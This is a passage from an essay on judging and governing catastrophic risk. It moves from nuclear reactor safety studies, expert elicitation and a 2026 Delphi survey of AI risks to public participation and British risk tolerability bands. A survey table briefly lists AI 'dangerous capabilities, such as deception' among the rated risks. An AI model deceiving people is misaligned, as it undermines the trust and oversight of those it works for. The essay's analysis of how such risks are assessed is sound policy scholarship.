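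The study was much better at showing which failures mattered most. The largest contributor to core melts in one type of reactor was a problem with a check valve (a one-way valve), and engineers had dealt with it by the time Lewis's group reported. They could do this without knowing whether the total chance of a core melt was one in 4,000 or one in 100,000. The group wanted the Commission to use the method more widely to set its priorities, and complained that it had neglected the study's finding that small leaks and human error were important sources of risk. One member, Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted that the method could give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could show.

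Others thought the study had overestimated the risk. The regulatory staff's review of the 1974 draft had judged its accident probabilities generally too conservative. In reply to Lewis, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average figure was most likely twelve times too high. It also found the error ranges too narrow by a factor of 13, which supports Lewis's criticism that the study understated its uncertainty.

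### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. Misleading instrument readings made the operators think the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency pumps, which were working, and about half the core melted.

The accident combined a small leak with human error, both of which WASH-1400 had listed among the main contributors to the risk. The containment building held and very little radioactivity escaped, which supported the prediction that most melts would do little harm outside the plant. Wellock's history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission credits the accident with rescuing the method. Official inquiries called for more use of it, and the agency later adopted safety goals that it could test with such calculations.

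The estimate of how often cores melt looks less accurate. By 1979 American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years. At the study's central figure of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time was about 2 per cent. Even at the top of the team's error range, one in 4,000, it was about 10 per cent. One accident cannot establish a rate, but the 1979 accident is good evidence that the true rate was higher than the central figure. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in *Nuclear Technology*, compared the prediction with records from American, foreign and naval reactors and concluded that the figure could not be too low. That conclusion is hard to accept now, but when the article appeared, engineers had not yet looked inside the damaged reactor and did not know how much of the core had melted.

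Three more reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, after roughly 14,000 reactor-years of nuclear power worldwide. Counting them as three independent accidents gives a much higher accident rate than counting them as one. They are closer to one accident, because a single tsunami knocked out the power to all three.

The operators at Three Mile Island also made a kind of mistake that is hard to include in a fault tree. An analyst can estimate how often workers forget to open a valve, but it is much harder to foresee that trained people will misunderstand what is happening and turn down a safety system they need.

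### Asking experts

Where Rasmussen's team had too little data, it had to rely on estimates based on judgement. Lewis and colleagues did not object to this in principle, noting that the odds at the start of a horse race match the results remarkably well in the long run. But the people who set those odds see the results of thousands of races, and no one has such practice with core melts or AI catastrophes.

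Expert elicitation is a structured way to obtain and combine experts' probability estimates. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) strongly recommend that AI developers use one such technique, the Delphi method. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons. An organiser then shows everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and the experts may revise their answers. After a few rounds, the organiser combines the results.

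Anonymity makes it harder for experts to defer to the most eminent person in the group, and reading each other's reasons can reveal that two of them understood a question differently. But some may move their estimates towards the middle only because other people's estimates are there. And if they all began with the same false assumption, more rounds will not remove it.

A simple average gives every expert equal weight. Performance-weighted pooling, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology, gives more weight to experts who do better on a set of test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a range that she is 90 per cent sure contains the answer. If she judges her own knowledge well, about nine in ten of her ranges will contain the right answer. The organisers also reward narrow ranges, because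 an expert who knows little can still capture the answer by giving a very wide range.

The weights can change the result substantially. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an accident at one in 1,000 and another puts it at one in 20. Their simple average is about one in 40. If the first expert gets nine times the weight of the second because she did better on the test, the weighted average is about one in 170.

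Testing experts on questions whose answers can be checked works best when those questions resemble the real one. A volcanologist's answers about past eruptions probably show something about how well she will judge the next one. There are no past AI catastrophes to ask about, so organisers would have to ask about things like test scores or cybercrime losses. People who do well on those questions may still be poor judges of catastrophe.

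### The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks drawn from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The survey had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030.

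The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

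Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe under business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
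| Concentration of power and wealth | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to rush | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't measure whether such experts are right. With mitigations, environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) also stayed above 10 per cent, and no risk fell below 5 per cent. The experts thought that users and the public were most exposed to the risks, and that AI developers and governments were most responsible for reducing them. They considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors.

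The value of these figures depends partly on who gave them. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from a database and through other participants' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other participants came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. People who think AI risks are small have less reason to take such jobs, write such papers or answer such a survey. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists government policymakers, staff of AI safety institutes and risk managers from large firms among the participants, so this was not a panel of activists. Still, 79 per cent came from Europe or North America, and Saeri and colleagues accept that the panel may have been more worried than experts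 in general.

Letting people rate only their own subjects also makes the ranking less reliable, since one risk may rank above another because its specialists are more pessimistic. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. When every expert chose the three risks that most concerned them, overreliance on AI came eighth, though it ranked twentieth for severity.

A bigger problem is that the definition of catastrophe treats $100 billion of damage as equivalent to a million deaths. That values each life at $100,000, while US agencies typically use a figure of around $10 million. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, but few people would put it in the same class as an event that killed a million. The threshold was originally $10 billion, but Saeri and colleagues raised it after a trial because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. They acknowledge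 that the different kinds of harm at each level may not be equivalent. So we cannot tell from the published figure whether the 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks mostly reflects expensive cybercrime or engineered pandemics.

Averages can also hide disagreement. If nine experts think a catastrophe has a 3 per cent chance and a tenth thinks 80 per cent, their average is nearly 11 per cent. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed sharply about catastrophic outcomes. They published their data, so others can work out the medians.

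Combining the 18 risks into one would also be a mistake because, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns, the categories overlap. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent, but the experts never gave that figure. Assuming independence made the danger look too small for the pumps, because both had to fail, but it would make the danger look too large here, because any one catastrophe is enough.

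### Scoring the forecasts

In September 2030 someone could count deaths and financial losses, but would find it much harder to decide how much of a rise in unemployment was due to AI, or whether the damage to democracy had reached a civilisational scale. If governments adopt strong new measures before then, the business-as-usual forecasts will describe conditions that never occurred.

If governments do little, though, and the harms are clear enough to count, the averages imply that about two or more of the 24 categories should reach the catastrophic level, since expected numbers can be added even when the risks overlap. If none did, this would be only weak evidence against the experts, because one shared cause might produce several catastrophes or none. The forecasts for smaller harms would be a better test because more of those harms are likely to happen.

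The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had run into the same difficulty in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament brought together specialists in threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics with superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Saeri and colleagues cite the specialists' estimate of a roughly 3 per cent chance of human extinction from AI this century. The superforecasters' estimate was several times lower. The organisers rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy, but months of discussion did not bring the two groups together, and neither had a result that could prove the other wrong. The superforecasters probably gave more weight to the fact that humanity has never gone extinct, and the specialists to how it might.

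Researchers later scored the tournament's short-term questions and found that neither group was clearly more accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' confidence about AI, but it does not show that the specialists were right about extinction, because someone can correctly predict that AI will improve quickly and still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

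The tournament's estimates for 2030, 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, were far below the Delphi study's, but they were for catastrophes that killed about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues also compared their results with a website's forecasts of the chance that AI would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, and found them "broadly consistent" to within a factor of ten. Estimates that differ by a factor of ten, such as 1 per cent and 10 per cent, could still lead a government to very different policies.

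### The dispute over numbers

Some critics object to putting numbers on such poorly understood risks at all. People remember the figure and forget the caveats, as happened with WASH-1400. A precise figure can also rest on assumptions that few readers would accept. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of reactor safety, found risk assessments that assumed ageing does no damage, though ageing materials had killed four workers. The assessments also assumed that reactor pressure vessels cannot fail, though brittle metal had forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to shut down.

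Defenders of numerical estimates reply that verbal ones hide assumptions even more. Two officials can agree that an accident is "very unlikely" when one means one in 100 and the other one in a million. Critics could point to the assumption about ageing because the analysts had to build it into a model. Jackson and colleagues argue that without probabilities, analysts have no systematic way to compare AI scenarios or decide which to deal with first. Some researchers have therefore begun to model the expected harm from AI misuse.

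Numbers expose assumptions only if outsiders can follow the calculation. Lewis's group spent a year on WASH-1400 and still found parts of it very hard to decipher, so most readers could not have understood them. Using numbers doesn't prevent wishful thinking either. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's managers and engineers gave odds of losing a shuttle that differed about a thousandfold.

Numerical estimates of risk are easiest to defend when analysts use them to compare designs. An engineer choosing between a third pump and a second switchboard can be wrong about how often pipes break and still choose correctly, because the error affects both options equally. An absolute estimate for something that has never happened, such as a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, is the hardest to defend. For cases with too little data, Lewis and colleagues advised analysts to state the limits of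 their knowledge and give bounds where they could, without pressure to quantify anything further. Wisakanto and colleagues propose a broadly similar method for AI, in which assessors place each risk in a broad band and record their assumptions.

A regulator with a range of estimates can check whether its decision would be the same at both ends. If it would require the same safeguard whether the chance of catastrophe was 1 per cent or 20 per cent, it does not need to settle on a figure before acting. If the decision would change, the regulator should find out which assumption affects the estimate most and fund research on it.

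## Who takes part in the judgement

A regulator that would act at a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe but not at 1 per cent has to decide where between them the limit lies. Better estimates of the risk would not determine that limit. Someone has to choose it, and the choice affects other people.

An appraisal is collective when people other than the developer have real powers in it. In the town with the chlorine plant, any resident might be able to put a hazard on the list. A toxicologist hired by the school might see the company's data and contest its estimate. The elected council would decide and have to answer each objection in writing. One of these powers may be worth little without the others. Residents who can raise a hazard but can't see the data must take the company's word on how serious it is, and a council that never has to answer objections can listen to everyone and then do what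 it had already planned.

A council that hears people's views but is free to ignore them has consulted those people without giving them a say. They have a say if their conclusion affects the outcome under a rule fixed in advance, such as a binding vote, a seat on the deciding body or a veto. A promise to take their views seriously is much weaker. In 2019 the French government had 150 citizens chosen by lot to propose ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. President Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but the citizens had no way to enforce the promise. He rejected three of the 149 proposals when he received them, and ministers and parliament weakened many others.

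### Why experts and the public rank risks differently

Giving the public a say matters more if the public would choose differently from experts. The American psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence on this in *Perception of Risk* (Science, 1987). In one study, he and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and a group of college students both ranked nuclear power first, while fifteen specialists in risk assessment ranked it twentieth. The specialists ranked X-rays seventh, and the League members ranked them twenty-second.

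The specialists' rankings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. Lay people could estimate those numbers moderately well when asked, but they did not use them to rank risks. The League members and students thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, and still ranked it the riskiest.

To find out what else they were counting, the researchers had people rate hazards on scales for particular characteristics, such as whether those exposed had chosen the risk, whether they could control it, and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers. One of these studies covered 81 hazards and 18 characteristics. Many of the scales rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces a group of related scales with a single score. Two factors accounted for most of the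 pattern:

- dread, which combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits;
- unfamiliarity, which combines being new, unobservable, unknown to science and slow to show its harm.

Bicycles score low on both dread and unfamiliarity, and nuclear reactor accidents score high on both. Caffeine scores high only on unfamiliarity, and handguns only on dread.

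Dread predicted lay people's judgements better than unfamiliarity did. The more a hazard was dreaded, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Specialists' judgements were only weakly related to either factor. Slovic also argued that an accident with a dreaded and unfamiliar technology alarms people because they see it as a sign of worse to come, which would explain why Three Mile Island cost the nuclear industry so much although it killed nobody at the time.

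The groups were small, and the researchers mostly analysed averages. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, later objected that using averages exaggerates how much the factors explain, because they account for a much smaller share of the differences between individuals. So dread is a good guide to which technologies will provoke public opposition, but not to what a particular resident thinks of the chlorine tank.

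One reading of these results is that the public misjudges risk. People overestimate deaths from vivid causes, such as tornadoes, and underestimate deaths from less dramatic ones, such as diabetes. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge, argued that public alarm pushes the US Congress into spending huge sums on tiny risks when the money could save more lives elsewhere. He wanted a small group of expert civil servants, insulated from politics, to set priorities.

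On the other reading, which Slovic favoured, lay people make some mistakes but also consider things that fatality figures leave out. A climber who dies on a mountain chose the risk and enjoyed the climbing. A child who dies of chlorine poisoning at school neither chose the risk nor gained from it, while someone else profited. A statistician would record one death in each case, but few people would think the two equally acceptable.

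Both readings are partly right, because dread mixes beliefs about facts with judgements of value. A chemist can correct a resident who fears the tank because she thinks chlorine explodes, but has no factual error to correct if she objects that nobody asked the parents. Catastrophic potential is the hardest part to classify, since the League members may have ranked nuclear power first simply because they expected a very bad accident one day. The dispute over the Reactor Safety Study showed that the experts of the time could not rule one out.

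### Combining analysis with discussion

In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the US National Research Council recommended an analytic-deliberative process to separate mistakes from values. In analysis, experts answer factual questions by methods that others can repeat. In deliberation, officials, scientists and the people affected discuss the issues and try to persuade one another. The two alternate. The group decides which questions the analysts should study, receives the results, and may then ask them to study something else.

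The committee wanted the science to be sound and to address what the participants needed to know. A flawless study of cancer would fail the second requirement if the town's main worry was a spill on the tanker route. Organisers also had to involve a wide enough range of people, early enough for them to affect the analysis. The committee did not want a full process for every routine permit, and it did not expect discussion to end in agreement.

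The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already tried something similar with drinking water. Water companies add chlorine to kill microbes, but the chlorine also reacts with organic matter to form compounds that may cause cancer. In 1992 EPA brought together water companies, health officials and environmental groups to negotiate limits on the compounds. The negotiators worried that using less chlorine might leave more microbes in the water, and found that nobody knew enough about either danger to set strict limits. They agreed on moderate limits and on a programme of measurements to inform a later rule. If EPA had only asked toxicologists for a safe dose of the compounds, it could have missed the danger from microbes.

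### A Danish panel on irradiated food

EPA's participants represented organisations, whereas the Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, recruited ordinary citizens for the consensus conferences it began holding in 1987. Richard Sclove, an American advocate of public participation, described the procedure in *Town Meetings on Technology* (1996). The organisers chose about fifteen volunteers of different ages, occupations and backgrounds, none of them specialists in the subject. Over two weekends the volunteers read briefing papers and wrote questions for the experts. They then questioned the experts in public and wrote a report with their conclusions. The experts could correct factual errors in the report but could not change its judgements.

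A 1989 conference considered whether Denmark should allow companies to irradiate food to kill bacteria and insects. Parliament later prohibited irradiation for everything except dry spices. Sclove credits the conference with influencing that decision, though nobody can say whether parliament would have done the same without it.

Food irradiation is also one of the four cases that Hansen and Tickner later classed as real false alarms. The panel was probably wrong if it opposed irradiation because it thought the food was harmful, but the later evidence does not refute the view that Danes would gain too little from it to justify any risk. Professional regulators reached nearly the same conclusion as the panel. The European Union's 1999 list of irradiated foods approved for all its members contained only dried herbs, spices and seasonings.

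The Board depended on politicians who wanted its advice. The Danish government withdrew its funding in 2011, and the organisation continued as an independent foundation.

### Asking the public about AI

*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports an early exercise of this kind on AI, run by the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies ways of governing new technologies. The project recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Over two weeks in June 2023, participants compared pairs of endings to a sentence about what they wanted from efforts to make AI safe, and voted for the one they preferred in each pair. They could also add their own endings. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool and participants wrote the other 44, including all of the top five.

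The top-ranked statement was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, because overreliance on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". A call for sufficient regulation came second, and a call to get rid of regulation came last. When the organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, the top three were oversight, understanding and governance. Misuse ranked highest among the categories about particular harms. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk.

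That conclusion may partly reflect how the statements were worded. The fourth-ranked statement was that AI should be used to help people and not to hurt them, which hardly anyone would vote against. A statement about one particular harm appeals mainly to people who worry about that harm. The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, such as one participant's view that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. This made sense for an exercise meant to guide the testing of AI models, but it meant that nobody could vote for not building the technology.

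OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant attending a roundtable, considering the findings and replying to them, but it remained free to decide what to do. Six participants joined the roundtable, and one said she could see herself becoming dependent on ChatGPT. In its published reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and pointed to grants and testing programmes it was already running. It did not commit to a particular test or date.

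More recent exercises have given people longer to think. In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva and Demoscan, an association that runs such events. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 40 citizens agreed on a list of issues and objectives and made 20 proposals. The organisers also surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Using both methods helps because a survey measures how common an opinion is among people who may never have thought about the subject, while an assembly shows what a few people conclude after studying it. The EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* describes the main finding as a paradox, because people use AI heavily despite serious concerns about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy. This is not unusual, since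 people also drive cars while worrying about crashes, but it shows that heavy use of a technology is poor evidence that people accept its risks.

The Swiss organisers wanted to inform public debate and had no power to carry out the proposals. The organisers of a one-day event in Edinburgh in spring 2026 had no such power either. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes the event, a stakeholder assembly of 99 people with an interest in the subject. One proposal from the event was to hold a citizens' assembly.

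### The argument for democratising extreme risks

The case for public participation is easiest to make for local and familiar risks. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make it for existential risks, those that threaten human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. (Cremer also devised the "canaries" method for early warnings.) Their argument has five main premises:

1. Nobody can say what counts as an existential catastrophe without saying what is valuable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who shaped the field, includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By his definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would be an existential catastrophe, as extinction in a nuclear war would be.
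2. The field's most influential writers hold unusual values. They tend to think that technologically enhanced beings could live better lives than ours, that we should maximise the total amount of well-being, and that effects on the far future matter most.
3. These values shape advice that looks technical. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* rates AI as the greatest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet recommends research into making advanced AI safe instead of delaying or stopping it.
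4. Bad advice could cause a catastrophe of its own. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance, with every citizen wearing cameras and microphones, as a protection against dangerous inventions. An autocrat could use the same system to stay in power.
5. Wider participation would make decisions fairer and better. The people who bear a risk are entitled to a say in it, diverse groups make fewer mistakes, and voters restrain extreme measures.

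Cremer and Kemp conclude that researchers should put their policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies and wait for ordinary citizens to approve them. They also want researchers to separate the study of how extinction might happen from the question of whether it would be bad, much as the Red Book committee separated risk assessment from policy.

Their evidence for the second premise is thin. They cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, but this doesn't show what the public thinks. They admit that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas. The argument can still hold, because it depends only on the weaker claim that people disagree about which futures are worth taking risks for.

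The fifth premise contains three claims of different strength. The most convincing is that citizens are entitled to a say, which does not depend on whether they judge well. For the claim about diversity, Cremer and Kemp rely on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse problem-solvers outperform a group of the ablest ones. But everyone in that model agrees on what makes one solution better than another, whereas Cremer and Kemp's argument starts from the fact that people disagree about this. The model therefore gives some reason to have a diverse group look for hazards, but not to have one choose between values. For the claim about restraint, they point out that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely. Yet one of their own examples of dangerous overreaction is the Patriot Act, which gave the US government wide powers of surveillance and detention. An elected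 Congress passed it 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Cremer and Kemp could reply that a frightened legislature is not a deliberative assembly, but then the restraint comes from taking time to deliberate, not from elections alone.

### Competence, speed, secrecy and manipulation

Critics doubt that lay people are competent to judge such risks. Cremer and Kemp answer that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, and that experts usually complain of too much public caution, about nuclear power or genetically modified crops, rather than too little. This shows that the public would not ignore catastrophes, but too much caution can also harm people, for example if they burn coal because they fear reactors. A better answer is to ask lay people questions they are suited to judge. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* recommends using assemblies to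 state what a society values and how much risk it will accept for it, which does not normally require them to diagnose an urgent technical incident. Lay people have also handled technical material before, as when a board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reviewed gene-splicing research in 1976.

Speed is a more serious problem. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European AI policy specialists in two rounds in 2024 for *Governing rapid technological change*. In the first round, 81 per cent thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Most thought new forms of citizen participation were highly desirable but much less probable, and participation came last when they ranked priorities for AI governance. One specialist remarked that democratic decisions are slow because every group in society has to be consulted. Only a few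 worked in industry, so reluctance among companies can't explain the low ranking.

An assembly can't meet in the middle of a cyberattack, but citizens can help set a limit beforehand. Officials can then enforce it within hours, just as a town's river authority would shut an outflow without holding another hearing. A limit written for this year's AI systems may not fit next year's, however, so the assembly would have to meet again.

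Some evidence also has to stay secret. A government can't show forty citizens how an AI system helped its testers design a pathogen. The citizens can say how large a chance of an epidemic they would accept without seeing those details, but they have to trust somebody's estimate of that chance. Independent reviewers with security clearance could check the estimate and publish their conclusion. Officials tend to keep more secret than they need to. Cremer and Kemp argue that secrecy about nuclear weapons may not have done much to stop their spread, and that it weakened democratic control over the people who had them.

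Whoever organises a deliberation can manipulate it through the choice of experts, the briefing papers and the wording of the question. The Danish procedure reduces this danger by letting the panel write its own questions. Politicians can also use an assembly to lend legitimacy to a decision they have already made, and several of the specialists in the survey by Ojanen and colleagues warned against such token participation. If the government says in advance which decision the assembly will affect, and has to publish its reasons for departing from the result, the public can at least see when an assembly is being used this way.

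### Ministers, an institute and a regulator

In autumn 2026 a British House of Commons committee took up the question of who should set the limits for AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first hearing, on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. The MPs immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, who had to respond in public. The MPs then questioned officials and the AI Security Institute, the government's centre for testing AI models.

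The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its proposals on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It found ten gaps in British safeguards, the first being that neither acceptable harm nor risk thresholds are defined. According to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology law, companies currently apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

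The committee would divide the work between three bodies. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept. The AI Security Institute would give them technical evidence. A new regulator, separate from the institute, would enforce the limits, with powers to demand independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training and prohibit a system's release.

There are good reasons to keep these jobs apart. Engineers at the institute may know better than anyone how likely a system is to help an attacker, but that gives them no special authority to say how many attacks the country should tolerate. Companies might show the institute less if it also punished them. Separation also makes it harder to slant the evidence to suit a decision. The former US Atomic Energy Commission faced this danger because it both promoted and regulated reactors.

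Ordinary people would have a say mainly through elections, in which they vote on AI along with taxes, hospitals and everything else. According to SCL, the committee thinks that companies, citizens and MPs should be able to find out who chose a limit, what evidence supports it and how they can challenge it. Knowing how to challenge a limit only helps if the right to challenge it is strong. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that in September another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for a single statutory body to which people could bring concerns about AI, and a public consultation on which uses to ban. Anyone could then raise a hazard, but ministers could still reject what the public told them.

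British ministers also can't set limits for the whole world, and most leading developers are in the United States and China. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called at the end of November for international agreement that humans must keep control of AI. He also announced a Cabinet committee, which he will chair, to pursue AI's opportunities while managing its dangers. Ministers would then weigh benefits and risks together, as a judgement of tolerability requires. But Cabinet committees meet in private, so MPs won't be able to hold ministers to specific limits unless ministers publish those limits and their reasons for choosing them.

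## How much risk is tolerable

Ministers who publish a limit also have to explain why they did not choose one ten times higher. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual order of work, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before anyone identifies or estimates the risks. This order makes it harder to choose a limit to suit the project, but the organisation still needs a basis for the number. The main candidates are the risks people already run, a comparison of costs and benefits, the answers the public gives when asked, and a flat prohibition.

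### Four sources for a limit

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to estimate how much risk people will accept. He argued that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and risk by trial and error. If so, the acceptable level can be inferred from records of past deaths. This method is known as revealed preferences. From figures on activities such as driving, flying and using electricity, Starr suggested that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

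Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power 1.8. For involuntary ones the power was about six, though that curve rested on only three points. The curves crossed, so there was no constant ratio of 1,000 between them. Some of the evidence for the cube rule came from miners' wages, but that relationship became roughly linear once Otway and Cohen subtracted the $2 an hour they estimated miners earned for the work itself rather than the danger. Many people who cited Starr's results left out his caveats.

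The main problem with Starr's method is that people may never have accepted the risks they ran, and better data would not fix this. Many of those who worked with asbestos in the mid-twentieth century did not know what it could do to them. Under Starr's method, their deaths would count as evidence that society accepts such a risk, so the method would allow a new dust that was equally useful and equally deadly.

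Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent, including a money value for each death avoided. Dutch engineers have used it to choose the height of sea dikes. It stops a regulator from spending a fortune to save one life when the same money could save fifty, but it does not limit the risk to any one person. Suppose a process earns £100 million a year and kills one of its ten operators every year, and no safeguard would help. British officials value preventing a death at about £2 million, so the process would easily pass a cost-benefit test, even though most people would close it.

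A third method is to ask people how much risk they would accept, which researchers call measuring expressed preferences. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to say how much risk would be acceptable. The members thought most of the current risks were too high, and saw little systematic relation between the risks and the benefits. This counts against Starr's assumption that society had already struck an acceptable balance. Later surveys partly supported him. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report that people tolerate more risk from activities they consider very beneficial, but that whether they chose the risk is only one of the characteristics that matter.

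People answering a questionnaire can demand less risk from everything without considering what they would give up. Their answers also depend on what they believe at the time. If frightened parents had set the limit on risk at the height of the British scare over the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine, officials might well have withdrawn the vaccine and exposed more children to measles.

The last method is to forbid an outcome however unlikely it is. A 1960 American law banned any colour additive that caused cancer in animals. In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration tried to permit a cosmetic dye, Orange No. 17, because it estimated the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than one in 19 billion. At that risk, if everyone then alive had used the dye for life, the expected number of cancers would have been at most about a quarter of one. A federal court ruled in 1987 that the law made no exception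 for trivial risks.

### The British bands

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, combines several of these methods. It defined three bands of risk in a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major accident hazards. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extends the bands to other hazards.

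| Band | Yearly chance of death for one person | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" and review it periodically |
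| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more, but the operator must still take any reasonably practicable measure |

HSE treats protection from the highest risks as a right that no benefit can override. For lower risks, it mostly weighs costs against benefits. It expects good technical practice at every level of risk, but not the best available technology everywhere, since that would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

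The upper limits are generous. A worker who faced a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 for forty years would have about a 4 per cent chance of being killed by the job. HSE set this limit with the hardest activities to control in mind, and says it rarely matters in practice. In 1999–2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work, and 1 in 21,000 in construction.

HSE calls its figures guidelines, and public concern can override them. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government proposed licensing adventure centres, a measure it normally reserves for work such as making explosives. The historical risk was low, but the public supported the scheme, and it came into force in 1996. The average risk can also be low while some people face a higher one. Gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, which is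 below HSE's lowest guideline, but HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants were at higher risk.

The cost of avoiding a risk also affects the limit. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of its general limit for the public. The limit for new housing is stricter because refusing planning permission costs less than altering a plant that already has homes nearby.

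### A second valve for the chlorine tank

A measure is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. English judges established this test in 1949, in a case about a miner killed by a fall of rock. The test favours safety, because a measure that costs somewhat more than it saves is still compulsory.

In the earlier example of the chlorine tank near the school, suppose, with invented figures, that a large release has a 1-in-5,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 20 of the 600 people within reach. Each of the 600 therefore has a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 150,000, which is in the tolerable band. A second shut-off valve would cut the chance of a release to 1 in 20,000.

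- Without the valve, the expected toll is 20/5,000, or 0.004 deaths a year. With it, the toll is 0.001.
- Over the valve's thirty-year life, it would prevent 0.09 deaths.
- At £2 million a death, that is worth £180,000.

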